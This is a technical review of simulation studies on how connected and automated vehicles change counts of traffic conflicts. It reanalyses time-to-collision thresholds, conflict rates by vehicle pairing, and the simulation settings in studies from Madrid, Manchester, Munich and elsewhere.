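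The driving rules may be one reason. Virdi's 2020 doctoral thesis, *Development of a Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Modelling Framework*, describes automated vehicles that react instantly, keep short gaps and travel in closely spaced groups called platoons. They also have their own rules for merging, accepting gaps and cooperating with others. A platoon on the main road takes up less space and leaves a longer gap behind it, so a human driver on the side road may no longer have to squeeze into a short one.

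The counting rule also affects these results. Virdi's team used a time-to-collision (TTC) limit of 1.5 seconds when the follower was human and 0.5 seconds when it was automated, according to the literature review in *Studying traffic safety during the transition period* (Miqdady, de Oña and colleagues, 2023). The lower limit can only reduce the count, so it cannot explain the rise in conflicts at the signalised junction. If automated followers had no conflicts, a 22% rise in the total would require about 53% more conflicts per vehicle among the remaining 80%.

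Automated vehicles do not always reduce conflicts at roundabouts. Deluka Tibljaš and colleagues (2018) simulated four roundabouts in Croatia, also with VISSIM, and found slightly more conflicts when automated vehicles were present. Karbasi and O'Hern (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, note that the automated vehicles in the Croatian study used the same car-following model as the human drivers. Virdi's automated vehicles had their own control program, so predicting the result requires knowing the driving rules as well as the type of junction.

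### Fewer crossing conflicts, more following conflicts

Karbasi and O'Hern's own simulations show that a total can obscure opposite trends. They used SUMO to model a grid of nine signalised junctions, with roads 400 metres long and a speed limit of 50 km/h. Left-turning vehicles could go at the same time as oncoming traffic, so many crossing conflicts remained despite the signals.

The human drivers followed the Krauss model, with a random element for imperfect driving. The researchers gave the automated vehicles shorter time gaps and tried three models for them: Krauss without the random element, the Intelligent Driver Model, and cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), which has an additional rule for avoiding collisions. They increased the share of automated vehicles in steps of 20%.

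| Vehicles in the grid | All conflicts | Following | Merging | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human | 3,236 | 12 | 26 | 3,198 |
| 20% automated, Krauss | 3,166 | 610 | 16 | 2,540 |
| 20% automated, Intelligent Driver Model | 3,155 | 652 | 19 | 2,484 |
| 20% automated, CACC | 2,630 | 100 | 22 | 2,508 |

Total conflicts fell by 2% or 3% with the first two models and by 19% with CACC. In the Krauss case, an increase of 598 following conflicts nearly offset a decrease of 658 crossing conflicts. That fiftyfold increase in following conflicts is not a realistic estimate. With only human drivers, there were 12 in the whole grid, because the Krauss model is built to keep followers at a safe distance. On a real signalised street, following conflicts would make up a much larger proportion of the total.

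In the results for the Krauss model, the number of crossing conflicts falls almost exactly in proportion to the number of human drivers.

| Share automated | Crossing conflicts in the simulation | 3,198 × share of human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,540 | 2,558 |
| 40% | 1,857 | 1,919 |
| 60% | 1,281 | 1,279 |
| 80% | 660 | 640 |

Each human driver apparently had as many crossing conflicts as before, while the automated vehicles had almost none that counted. The automated vehicles may have crossed more safely, but Karbasi and O'Hern also used a TTC limit of 0.5 seconds for them and 1.5 seconds for human drivers. An automated vehicle could therefore cross with a TTC of one second without adding to the count. Applying the 1.5-second limit to every vehicle would show how much of the fall in conflicts comes from how the automated vehicles drive.

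The researchers also modelled a single junction without signals at three levels of traffic. With the Krauss model and 20% of vehicles automated, conflicts fell from 137 to 119 at 1,200 vehicles an hour, from 211 to 157 at 1,500, and from 524 to 482 at 1,800. Following conflicts rose from zero to 5, 14 and 54 respectively, but crossing conflicts fell by more.

In *Evaluating urban network efficiency and safety impacts of connected and autonomous vehicles*, Sauciur, Molan and colleagues (2025) simulated 13 square kilometres of downtown San Jose in VISSIM. They found a similar trade-off: as the share of automated vehicles rose, crossing conflicts fell, but rear-end and lane-change conflicts increased. Average delay fell by up to 7%, though allowing longer platoons brought little extra benefit. The researchers suggest this is because signals and traffic joining from many directions keep interrupting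 the platoons.

The San Jose team describes the overall result as an improvement in safety. This may be right even if total conflicts do not fall, because crossing conflicts are usually more dangerous than rear-end conflicts. A study that counted only rear-end conflicts could not detect a shift from crossing to rear-end conflicts.

### Two peaks in Madrid

Antonakaki, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Automation Systems Penetration and Traffic Safety*, used Aimsun to model about two square kilometres of Villaverde, a district of Madrid. The model has 23 kilometres of road, 5,784 car trips, 716 trips by heavy vehicles and 23 bus routes. The team raised the automated share of cars and heavy vehicles from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They ran the simulation ten times at each step and recorded ten minutes of traffic per run.

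SSAM found 242,150 conflicts, or about 2,200 per ten-minute run if that figure covers all 110 runs. A district with a few thousand vehicles does not have that many alarming encounters in ten minutes, so most of these conflicts must be events that real drivers would barely notice.

Conflicts peaked when 40% and 100% of vehicles were automated. They fell between 40% and 60% and rose again between 80% and 100%. Rear-end conflicts became more common as the share increased, while lane-change and crossing conflicts became rarer. The paper is inconsistent about the first peak, since its discussion describes conflicts as decreasing at a share of about 40%.

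The researchers attribute the extra rear-end conflicts to automated vehicles leaving conservative distances and keeping strictly to the rules, which surprises the more aggressive human drivers behind them. But they gave the automated cars in this simulation an aggressive driving profile and used a cautious one only for heavy vehicles. Heavy vehicles made 11% of the trips, so when 40% of vehicles were automated, cautious automated vehicles made up only about 4% of traffic and aggressive ones about 36%.

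In their conclusions, the researchers give nearly the opposite explanation, that automated vehicles surprise human drivers by keeping smaller gaps than humans expect. This explanation fits the aggressive profile better, but the simulated drivers respond to gaps and speeds and have no expectations about who is driving the car ahead. Human surprise also cannot explain the peak at 100%, when every car and heavy vehicle is automated.

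How the team counted conflicts may explain that peak. The team reports using a TTC limit of 0.5 seconds for automated vehicles, but at a share of 100%, most of the recorded conflicts had a TTC between 0.9 and 1.3 seconds, too long to count under that limit. The paper's abstract defines a conflict as any TTC below 1.5 seconds. If the team applied this limit to all vehicles, part of the second peak just reflects how closely the automated cars follow one another.

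A study by Xie and colleagues, which Miqdady's team reviewed, also found that higher levels of automation could increase conflicts. The study used 1.5 seconds for every vehicle.

Records with a TTC of zero were most frequent when 10% of vehicles were automated. Antonakaki and colleagues take this as a sign that a few automated vehicles disrupt traffic. But such records often come from faults in the model, and it is impossible to tell whether the automated vehicles caused more dangerous situations or only more simulation errors without checking the animation.

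### Manchester, Leicester and Athens

LEVITATE, a research project funded by the European Union, also used Aimsun and SSAM but found mostly falling conflicts. Because nobody knew how future automated vehicles would drive, the project defined two generations. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, the first generation was less capable than a human driver and kept longer gaps, while the second exceeded human abilities. Sha, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Network-wide safety impacts of dedicated lanes for connected and autonomous vehicles*, list the settings, of which these are the average values for cars:

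| | Human driver | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time when following | 0.8 s | 0.9 s | 0.4 s |
| Normal braking | 3.4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Hardest braking | 5 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 9 m/s² |
| TTC limit for a conflict | 1.5 s | 1.0 s | 0.5 s |

Sha and colleagues applied these settings to 13 square kilometres of suburban Manchester, including the M602 motorway and the A6, a major road. They simulated the evening peak, with about 23,000 car trips. All the automated cars were first-generation at shares of 20% and 40%, and second-generation cars appeared only when 60% of cars were automated.

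Without a lane reserved for automated vehicles, conflicts per vehicle-kilometre tended to fall as the share of automated vehicles rose. When 80% of cars were automated, the rate was 53% to 58% lower than with human drivers only, depending on the road layout. This fall is partly due to the vehicles also becoming more capable and the TTC limit becoming less strict. At low shares, the change in capability is no longer a problem, but the TTC limit still is, because it was already 1.0 second for a first-generation car.

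Sha and colleagues also tested four layouts with a lane reserved for automated vehicles and buses. When 20% of cars were automated, conflicts rose above the all-human level in three of the four. They attribute this to differences in driving style and to congestion in the remaining lanes. On a road with two lanes in each direction, reserving one each way leaves a single lane for the 80% of cars driven by people. Their breakdown of conflicts at this share supports the congestion explanation more strongly. Compared with the same traffic without a reserved lane, conflicts increased between human drivers, but only slightly between human drivers and automated vehicles.

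The exception was a reserved lane on the nearside of the major road, which reduced conflicts by about 8% compared with no reserved lane. So in Manchester, at least part of the rise at a low share came from the road layout rather than from how automated vehicles drive.

Miqdady and colleagues report that Guériau and Dusparic used SUMO to simulate a motorway, a national road and an urban network with a mix of driver-assisted and automated vehicles. Conflicts rose by 30% at low shares of these vehicles and fell by 50% to 80% at high shares, but congestion contributed more to the conflicts than the share did.

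LEVITATE researchers repeated the analysis in Leicester and Athens. In *Road safety related impacts within the Levitate project*, Weijermars, de Zwart and colleagues report that conflicts per vehicle-kilometre fell by almost 90% when all vehicles were automated, with similar results in all three cities. They left goods vehicles out of this calculation because those vehicles accounted for an unrealistically large share of conflicts. In *Evaluating the network-level road safety impacts of connected and automated vehicles*, Chaudhry, Sha and colleagues (2021) found a clear improvement in the three cities when the fleet consisted only of cars, but more complicated results when it included freight and public transport. They say the early and transitional phases in particular need further research and field trials.

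The project also converted its conflicts into expected crashes, and *From conflicts to crashes* describes a similar conversion for the centre of Athens.

### The records that LEVITATE removed

Before comparing shares, the LEVITATE researchers deleted every conflict with a TTC of 0.1 seconds or less. Many conflicts in the Manchester model fell in this range, and they attributed them to faults in Aimsun, SSAM or both, such as unfinished lane changes in dense traffic. The Madrid result at a share of 10% consists entirely of conflicts that the LEVITATE researchers would have deleted.

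Sha and colleagues also found that the number of very low TTCs depends on how often the simulator updates the vehicles' positions. With only human drivers, most conflicts had a TTC of around 1.4 seconds when positions were updated every 0.4 seconds, but many more were close to zero when they were updated every 0.1 seconds. A car travelling at 14 m/s moves 5.6 metres in 0.4 seconds, which is more than its own length, so a brief overlap can begin and end between two updates.

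The Madrid study used simulation steps of 0.4 seconds, and the Manchester study used steps of 0.1 seconds. The longer step limits which driving styles can be simulated, because reaction times in Aimsun must be multiples of the step. A 0.4-second step allows reaction times of 0.4 and 0.8 seconds, but not the first-generation value of 0.9 seconds.

These differences make it impossible to attribute the contrast between the two cities to driving style alone. Still, conflicts on ordinary lanes rose with the aggressive cars in Madrid but not with the cautious cars in Manchester, which is the reverse of what the Madrid team's main explanation would predict.

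### Studies that find a fall from the start

Sekar and Nezamoddini (2025), in *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments*, used SUMO to simulate a signalised junction with four three-lane approaches. Human drivers kept a time gap of 1.5 seconds and automated vehicles 0.8 seconds. As the share of automated vehicles rose from zero to 40%, the average number of safety violations fell 13%, from 5,540 to 4,817. The researchers based these violations mainly on time to collision (TTC), so they are comparable to conflicts.

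A computer program ran this junction in place of ordinary signal control. It learned by trial and error when to change the lights and how to distribute vehicles among the lanes, and its training penalised dangerous encounters as well as delay. The automated vehicles sent it their positions and planned movements ten times a second, without errors or lost messages. Checks on TTC and minimum gaps also restricted what the program could do.

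In a separate comparison, the program produced 3.58 violations per 100 vehicles, 29% fewer than the 5.06 with fixed signal timings. Better signal control therefore reduced violations more than automating 40% of the vehicles did. The study is good evidence that automated vehicles need not increase conflicts at a well-controlled junction, but it does not show how they would affect conflicts on a street with conventional signals.

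Karbasi, Zheng and O'Hern (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Automated Vehicles on the Safety and Operation*, also found fewer conflicts when automated vehicles joined human drivers on a low-speed urban grid. The network could carry more vehicles before traffic began to break down, which matters because their method relates conflicts to congestion.

On motorways, simulations often find fewer conflicts even at low shares. Miqdady and colleagues modelled 20 kilometres of the GR-30 motorway at Granada in Aimsun, using cautious automated driving and fifteen runs per fleet. Conflicts fell by 18.9% with their first mixed fleet, which had 75% ordinary vehicles, 20% with driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2, and 5% automated vehicles at Level 3. The team used a lower time-to-collision (TTC) limit only for following vehicles at Level 3 and above. If that 5% of vehicles had previously caused 5%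 of conflicts, the lower limit could account for at most about 5 percentage points of the fall.

Most of the improvement must therefore have come from how the vehicles drove, including those with driver assistance. The simulated traffic was also light, representing an off-peak hour without congestion. The model does not represent queues at red lights or drivers turning across oncoming cars.

Papadoulis, Quddus and Imprialou simulated a motorway in VISSIM and found an even clearer benefit at a low share of automated vehicles. With a quarter of the vehicles automated, conflicts fell by 12% to 47%, depending on the day of the week simulated. They applied the same 1.5-second limit to all vehicles, so a more lenient limit for automated followers cannot explain the drop.

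But even motorway studies have produced different results. Karbasi and O'Hern cite a study by Zhang and colleagues (2021) in which automated vehicles increased conflicts on a freeway by up to 300% when they could use any lane. Restricting them to managed lanes reduced conflicts from 63 to none. The simulated human drivers followed Wiedemann's model and the automated vehicles followed the Intelligent Driver Model, so the two groups responded differently to the same gap.

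### What separates the rises from the falls

The table compares the results at low shares. The last column gives the change from traffic with no automated vehicles.

| Study | Junction or network | Automated driving style | Lowest share tested | Conflicts at low shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virdi and colleagues | Signalised junction | Instant reaction, short gaps | 10% | Up 22% at 20% |
| Virdi and colleagues | Diverging diamond interchange | Instant reaction, short gaps | 10% | Up 33% at 20% |
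| Virdi and colleagues | Priority junction | Instant reaction, short gaps | 10% | Down 87% at 20% |
| Virdi and colleagues | Roundabout | Instant reaction, short gaps | 10% | Down 62% at 20% |
| Antonakaki and colleagues | Villaverde, Madrid | Aggressive cars, cautious heavy vehicles | 10% | Up, with a peak at 40% |
| Guériau and Dusparic | Motorway, national road and urban network | Mixed with driver assistance | 2.5% | Up 30% |
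| Sha and colleagues | Manchester, no reserved lane | Cautious | 20% | Downward trend |
| Sha and colleagues | Manchester, reserved lane | Cautious | 20% | Up at 20% in three of four layouts |
| Sauciur and colleagues | Downtown San Jose | Travel in platoons | Various | Crossing down, rear-end and lane-change up |
| Karbasi and O'Hern | Nine signalised junctions | Short gaps, three models | 20% | Down 2% to 19% at 20% |
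| Karbasi and O'Hern | Junction without signals | Short gaps, Krauss model | 20% | Down 8% to 26% at 20% |
| Sekar and Nezamoddini | Junction with learned signal control | Short gaps | 20% | Down 13% at 40% |
| Miqdady and colleagues | Motorway at Granada | Cautious | 5%, plus 20% with driver assistance | Down 19% |

Driving style alone does not separate the studies that found a rise in conflicts from those that found a fall. Vehicles with short gaps appear in both groups, and Virdi's team found both a rise and a fall with the same vehicles. In these studies, cautious driving appears mostly with falls, although it is a common explanation for rises at low shares. The only cautious vehicles that produced a rise were those in Manchester's reserved lanes, where human drivers had also lost road space.

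The mix of conflict types explains more of the variation in results. Suppose that automating 20% of vehicles raises rear-end conflicts by 30% and reduces crossing conflicts by 20%. With the same vehicles driving the same way, total conflicts would rise by 20% at a signalised junction where 80% of conflicts are rear-end, but fall by 10% at a priority junction where only 20% are. This fits the results for Virdi's four junctions. It also explains how conflicts could fall on Karbasi and O'Hern's signalised grid, where nearly 99% of conflicts were crossing conflicts before any vehicles were automated.

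The TTC limit can then determine whether a small change appears as an increase or a decrease. If automated vehicles drove exactly like humans and the TTCs of conflicts were spread evenly between zero and 1.5 seconds, counting conflicts with an automated follower only below 0.5 seconds would remove two thirds of them. With 20% of vehicles automated, the total would fall by 13% even though driving had not changed. The 2% and 3% reductions on Karbasi and O'Hern's grid are smaller than this, so they are weak evidence that traffic became safer. The increases at Virdi's signalised junctions are stronger evidence of a real change in the simulated traffic, because they appeared even though the same lower limit excluded many conflicts with automated followers.

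Researchers could analyse the same vehicle paths twice, once with a limit of 1.5 seconds for all vehicles and once with the lower limit for automated followers. This would take little extra work and would help show whether a change in conflicts comes from how vehicles drive or from how conflicts are counted. If conflicts rise under both rules, the lower limit is not the cause, and the next step is to find out which vehicles are involved.

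## Which pairs of vehicles produce the extra conflicts

The share of automated vehicles determines how common each of the four follower-leader pairings is. If each pairing also has its own constant rate of conflicts, adding up the conflicts from all four gives the total at any share. Reversing the calculation can show which pairings account for a rise in published totals. Sadid and Antoniou published enough detail about their Munich simulation to do this, and the result does not fit the usual explanation that mixing two driving styles causes the extra conflicts.

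### The arithmetic of mixing

Let $p$ be the share of automated vehicles, and suppose automated and human-driven vehicles are randomly ordered in traffic. Each vehicle in a leader-follower pair is then human-driven with probability $1-p$. Both vehicles are human-driven in $(1-p)^2$ of all pairs, and both are automated in $p^2$. A human-driven vehicle follows an automated one in $p(1-p)$ of pairs, and an automated vehicle follows a human-driven one in another $p(1-p)$.

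Now multiply each proportion by the number of conflicts that such a pair produces. If the rate for two human drivers is set to 1, the total compared with all-human traffic is

$$\frac{C(p)}{C(0)} = (1-p)^2 + p(1-p)\,(r_{HA}+r_{AH}) + p^2\,r_{AA}$$

Here $r_{HA}$ is the rate for a human behind an automated vehicle, $r_{AH}$ the rate for an automated vehicle behind a human, and $r_{AA}$ the rate for two automated vehicles. A rate of 1.5 means 50% more conflicts per pair than for two human drivers.

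Whether conflicts rise at first depends only on the two mixed rates, because pairs of automated vehicles are still so rare. Replacing one vehicle in a long line of human-driven vehicles with an automated one removes two human pairs and adds two mixed pairs, one in front of the new vehicle and one behind it. Conflicts increase only if the new pairs together produce more of them than the old pairs did. In the formula, the slope at $p=0$ is $r_{HA}+r_{AH}-2$, which is positive only if the mixed rates average more than 1.

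Automated vehicles can therefore have few conflicts when following other vehicles and still increase the total. If they have half as many conflicts as human drivers when following a human, the total rises once human drivers have over 50% more conflicts when following an automated vehicle than when following another human.

The formula also shows when a rise turns into a fall. Writing $m$ for the average of the two mixed rates, the total peaks at

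$$p^* = \frac{m-1}{2m-1-r_{AA}} \qquad \text{where it equals} \qquad 1+\frac{(m-1)^2}{2m-1-r_{AA}}$$

The total peaks before 100% automation only if $m$ is greater than both 1 and $r_{AA}$, meaning that mixed pairs have more conflicts than either kind of same-type pair. If two automated vehicles have even more conflicts than a mixed pair, the total keeps rising until full automation. When there is a peak, the total returns to its starting level at twice the share at which it peaks.

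The peak in conflicts can be small. Suppose that a pair of automated vehicles has half as many conflicts as a pair of human-driven ones. If mixed pairs have 20% more conflicts than human-driven pairs, conflicts peak when 22% of vehicles are automated, at only 4% above the starting level. A handful of simulation runs could easily miss that. If mixed pairs have twice as many conflicts as human-driven pairs, the peak comes when 40% of vehicles are automated, at 40% above the starting level.

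At the signalised junction that Virdi's team simulated, conflicts rose 22% when 20% of vehicles were automated and fell 48% when 90% were. The formula roughly fits both results if mixed pairs have conflicts at about 1.8 times the rate of human pairs, and automated pairs at about 0.2 times. This shows how large the mixing effect would have to be at that junction, but it does not test the formula, because two results can always fix two unknown rates and Virdi's platoons break the assumption of random order.

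### What happened in Munich

Sadid and Antoniou simulated Munich's city centre in SUMO, with morning peak traffic and with 30% less. They raised the share of automated vehicles in steps of 20% and ran each case twelve times, for a total of 144 runs. They counted an encounter as a conflict if the time to collision (TTC) was 1.5 seconds or less, using the same threshold for human-driven and automated vehicles.

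| Share automated | Conflicts in the peak | Change | Conflicts with 30% less traffic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16,455 | | 8,894 | |
| 20% | 22,154 | +35% | 13,721 | +54% |
| 40% | 27,661 | +68% | 17,596 | +98% |
| 60% | 26,586 | +62% | 17,031 | +91% |
| 80% | 17,985 | +9% | 10,927 | +23% |
| 100% | 12,413 | −25% | 6,592 | −26% |

Random variation between runs cannot explain the rise. In the peak, each of the twelve runs at a share of 20% had at least 33% more conflicts than any run with human drivers only. The share that produces the most conflicts is less certain, because the difference between 40% and 60% was not statistically significant.

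Longer travel times explain only part of the increase in conflicts. Average travel time rose by about 10% at shares of 20% and 40%. Assuming the same number of vehicles made the trip, conflicts per hour of driving still rose by about 53% at the 40% share.

Sadid and Antoniou modelled human drivers with the Intelligent Driver Model and automated vehicles with the Krauss model. They used SUMO's default lane-changing rules for both. The settings for human drivers stayed the same throughout, but those for automated vehicles differed with each share of these vehicles in traffic.

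| | Humans | Automated, 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time gap (s) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Minimum gap (m) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Deceleration (m/s²) | 2.6 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Random imperfection | none | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The last row is surprising because only the simulated automated vehicles drove erratically. In the Krauss model, the imperfection setting makes a vehicle drop below its intended speed by a random amount at each step. The basic Intelligent Driver Model, used for the simulated humans, has no such term. *Microscopic Behavioral Modelling, and Simulation-based Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles Deployment Scenarios* (Sadid, 2025) cites earlier work that assumed the opposite, with an imperfection of 0.5 for human drivers and zero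 for connected automated vehicles.

### The rate for each kind of pair

Sadid and Antoniou also published the number of conflicts for each kind of pair at shares of 40% and 80%, but did not convert these counts into rates. The rates below, and all figures derived from them, were calculated for this report from those counts, on the assumption that the vehicles were in random order and every conflict was between a follower and its leader.

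With only human drivers, the simulation produced 16,455 conflicts in the peak. When 40% of vehicles are connected and automated, pairs of human drivers make up 36% of all pairs, so at an unchanged rate they would have had 5,924 conflicts. They had 6,218 in the simulation, which gives a rate of 1.05. The other rates are calculated the same way.

| Pair, at a share of 40% | Proportion of pairs | Conflicts | Conflicts at the all-human rate | Calculated rate |
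|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human behind human | 36% | 6,218 | 5,924 | 1.05 |
| Human behind automated | 24% | 7,120 | 3,949 | 1.80 |
| Automated behind human | 24% | 7,109 | 3,949 | 1.80 |
| Both automated | 16% | 7,214 | 2,633 | 2.74 |

The mixed rates average well above 1, which satisfies the condition for an initial rise. Mixed pairs account for 56% of the 11,206 extra conflicts at this share, pairs of automated vehicles for 41% and pairs of human-driven vehicles for 3%. At a share of 20%, where two automated vehicles rarely meet, mixed pairs would account for about 72% of the extra conflicts if the rates stayed the same.

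Pairs of automated vehicles had the highest conflict rate by far, even though both vehicles used identical equations and settings. The rate for mixed pairs was 1.80, slightly below the midpoint of 1.89 between the rates for the two types of matching pair. Sadid and Antoniou attribute the rise in conflicts to the difference between the two driving styles, which makes vehicles adjust their speed more often, but if that were the main cause, mixed pairs should have the most conflicts. The simplest reading is that these automated vehicles were prone to conflicts whichever type of vehicle was next to them, and that each one added to a pair raised the pair's rate by about 0.8 or 0.9.

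The two mixed orders may have nearly equal figures because the same conflicts were counted in both. Sadid and Antoniou treat the first vehicle named in each pair as the follower, but SUMO does not record conflicts that way by default. According to *SSM Device*, the documentation for SUMO's conflict-logging tool, each equipped vehicle records its encounters both as follower and as leader. Sadid and Antoniou equipped every vehicle, so unless they filtered out the duplicates, a conflict between a human-driven vehicle and an automated one would appear once in each mixed row, whichever vehicle was behind.

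That would explain why the two counts differ by only 11. It may be only part of the explanation, since perfect duplicates would make the counts identical, and they differ by 7% at a share of 80% in lighter traffic. Still, the counts are poor evidence on whether the human or the automated vehicle tended to be the follower. This doesn't affect the total, because the formula uses only the sum of the two mixed rates, and if every conflict was counted twice, dividing by the all-human figure would cancel the doubling.

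SUMO's tool also logs conflicts between vehicles that cross or merge, and the Munich counts do not separate these from following conflicts. The formula also works for crossing and merging conflicts if the vehicles meet at random, although neither vehicle is then a follower in the ordinary sense. Random order is an approximation, since automated vehicles may cluster.

### Why conflicts fell again

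If conflict rates were the same at every share, the rates at 40% would predict the totals at other shares. They predict the total well at 20% but badly at higher shares.

| Share automated | Conflicts in the simulation | Predicted from the rates at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22,154 | 22,300 |
| 40% | 27,661 | 27,661 (by construction) |
| 60% | 26,586 | 33,200 |
| 80% | 17,985 | 39,000 |
| 100% | 12,413 | 45,100 |

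The predicted total is within 1% of the simulated total at 20%, but more than double it at 80%. In lighter traffic, the prediction is about 4% too high at 20% and again more than double the simulated total at 80%.

The automated vehicles' settings changed at the point where the prediction fails. At 20% and 40% the vehicles drove almost identically, with a time gap of 0.8 seconds. From 60% onwards they kept a gap of 1.0 second, the same as the human drivers, so the larger share of automated vehicles cannot alone explain the later fall in conflicts. According to the formula, conflicts would have kept rising without a peak if the settings from 40% had stayed in place.

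Comparing conflicts per follower shows which vehicles improved. The rate for human followers is the number of conflicts attributed to them divided by the number of human drivers, and the rate for automated followers is calculated the same way. All-human traffic again has a rate of 1. This calculation does not assume that vehicles are in random order.

| Conflicts per follower | 40% automated | 80% | 100% |
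|---|---|---|---|
| Human, peak | 1.35 | 1.35 | |
| Automated, peak | 2.18 | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Human, 30% less traffic | 1.59 | 1.54 | |
| Automated, 30% less traffic | 2.56 | 1.15 | 0.74 |

Human drivers had about 35% more conflicts in the peak at both the 40% and 80% shares. The automated vehicles, whose settings had changed, had less than half as many at 80% as at 40%. If SUMO recorded each conflict twice, these figures are conflicts per driver, whether leading or following, rather than per follower, but the contrast is the same.

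A difference of 0.2 seconds in the time gap can plausibly matter this much, because the lowest TTC that the Krauss model allows in ordinary following rises with the time gap. With the settings for 40%, TTC can fall below 1.5 seconds when the two vehicles' speeds average less than 2.6 m/s (9 km/h). With the settings for 60%, they must average less than 1.6 m/s (6 km/h), so a narrower range of queue speeds can produce conflicts. Sadid also tested the time gap in a simulated district where every vehicle was automated and followed the Krauss model. Lengthening the time gap from 0.25 to 1.0 second cut conflicts by about 84%, and raising the minimum gap from 0.25 to 1.5 metres cut them by about 82%.

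### Where the settings came from

The short gap at low shares is odd because the settings were supposed to be optimal. Sadid and Antoniou took them from *Simulation-based Optimization of Autonomous Driving Behaviors* (Sadid, Qurashi and Antoniou, 2022). Sadid's dissertation includes a later version of that work, in which a search program tried many combinations of settings in Maxvorstadt, a district of central Munich, to find the shortest travel time, the fewest conflicts or a compromise between them, depending on the goal.

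The Munich settings for shares of 40%, 60% and 100% are the same ones that produced the fewest conflicts in Maxvorstadt at 33%, 67% and 100%. So the vehicles that raised conflicts by 68% were using settings chosen to minimise conflicts. This could happen for at least two reasons.

One difference is that the human drivers in Maxvorstadt followed Wiedemann's model with a time gap of 1.5 seconds, whereas those in the Munich study followed the Intelligent Driver Model with a gap of 1.0 second. Settings that work well among the first drivers may not work well among the second. Sadid recommends using the same model for human and automated vehicles in future work, to show more accurately how the share of automated vehicles affects traffic.

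The other is that the search may not have found the best time gap. At a share of 33%, the result was 0.8 seconds in peak traffic but 1.0 second with 30% less traffic. When few vehicles are automated, their settings have less influence on the total, so the best value is harder to distinguish from nearby ones. The Munich study used the peak-traffic settings at both levels of demand. In Sadid's tests of the time gap, 1.0 second was also the longest value, so a longer gap might have reduced conflicts further.

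The pair counts at 80% allow a rough guess at how the longer gap would have affected conflicts at low shares. At 80%, mixed pairs had about 1.2 times the all-human conflict rate, and pairs of automated vehicles about 1.0 times. If these rates also applied at lower shares, and pairs of human drivers stayed at the all-human rate, conflicts would rise by about 7% at a share of 20% and 10% at 40%, instead of 35% and 68%. This estimate is fragile because pairs of human drivers had a calculated 1.9 times the all-human rate at 80%, so their conflicts clearly depended on the surrounding traffic as well as the pair. Rerunning all the shares with one fixed set of settings would test the estimate directly.

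### Uneven speeds

Sadid and Antoniou also used a regression to estimate how the share of connected and automated vehicles affects conflicts when traffic flow and the variation in average speed are held constant. Converted into percentages, the estimates are much smaller than the raw changes at low shares.

| Share automated | Raw change in the peak | Change at equal flow and speed variation |
|---|---|---|
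| 20% | +35% | +4% |
| 40% | +68% | +13% |
| 60% | +62% | +8% |
| 80% | +9% | none |
| 100% | −25% | −50% |

Greater variation in speed went with more conflicts, which suggests that much of the rise came with stop-and-go traffic. The automated vehicles may still have contributed to that part of the rise by making speeds less even. If they did, holding speed variation equal removes part of their effect. The 13% is better understood as the part of the rise at 40% that uneven speeds and changes in flow do not explain. The regression also cannot separate the effect of the share from that of the settings, because both changed together.

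The U.S. Department of Transportation's summary, *Simulation Study on Automated Vehicles in Munich, Germany* (2025), reports the 25% fall in conflicts at full automation but not the rise at 20% to 80%. Its subtitle states that increasing the share of automated vehicles reduced conflicts because they react quickly, but in the simulation conflicts rose with the share up to 40%. The 25% fall came from a count that applied the same 1.5-second limit to all vehicles, which makes no allowance for faster reactions.

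### Counting again with a lower limit

Sadid and Antoniou made that allowance in a separate recount, which used lower TTC limits for automated followers and kept 1.5 seconds for human followers. Both counts used the same vehicle paths, so any difference between them comes only from the counting rule. The table gives the change from all-human traffic, calculated from their counts.

| Limit for automated followers | 40% automated, peak | 80%, peak | 100%, peak | 40%, with 30% less traffic |
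|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | +68% | +9% | −25% | +98% |
| 1.25 s | +6% | −36% | −58% | +21% |
| 1.0 s | +2% | −42% | −65% | +17% |
| 0.75 s | −9% | −60% | −84% | +6% |

In peak traffic with 40% of vehicles connected and automated, lowering the limit by a quarter of a second shrinks the rise in conflicts from 68% to 5.5%. At a limit of 0.75 seconds, conflicts fall. In lighter traffic, they still rise under every limit.

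The first step has such a large effect because most of the automated followers' conflicts had a TTC just below the 1.5-second limit. At a 40% share in the peak, 10,297 of their 14,323 conflicts (72%) had a TTC between 1.25 and 1.5 seconds, and only 532 had one between 1.0 and 1.25 seconds. At full automation, with the longer time gap, 44% were just below the limit, so the short-gap vehicles were evidently producing many marginal conflicts.

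Human drivers may also have produced marginal conflicts, but Sadid and Antoniou did not publish a recount for them. The comparison therefore uses a threshold of 1.25 seconds for automated followers and 1.5 seconds for human followers. Using 1.25 seconds for everyone would also lower the all-human total, and the rise at 40% might then be larger than 5.5%.

The recount also leaves the number of conflicts with a human follower unchanged. When automated vehicles make up 40% of peak traffic, the human drivers in the other 60% would have had 9,873 conflicts as followers at the all-human rate. They had 13,338 under every version of the limit, or 35% more per driver. The total barely rises at 1.25 seconds only because the lower limit removes enough conflicts from the automated followers to offset nearly all of this increase. In lighter traffic, the increase per human driver was 59%.

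## Human drivers behind automated vehicles

Human drivers in the Munich simulation had about 35% more conflicts in the peak once automated vehicles joined the traffic, but the published counts could not show which vehicle was following which. The usual explanation for a rise in conflicts at low shares of automated vehicles is that a human driver following one expects it to keep going when it brakes, and responds only after much of the gap has gone.

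### Why a following driver may brake too late

An automated vehicle can surprise the driver behind by braking harder or earlier than a person would, or by braking where most people would carry on. In Oliveira's simulation of an avenue in Fortaleza, automated vehicles brake early because they receive the timing of the traffic signals. When one cannot reach the junction before the light changes, it slows down while the light is still green so that it arrives at the start of the next green. The driver behind sees a green light and has no obvious reason to expect the car ahead to slow.

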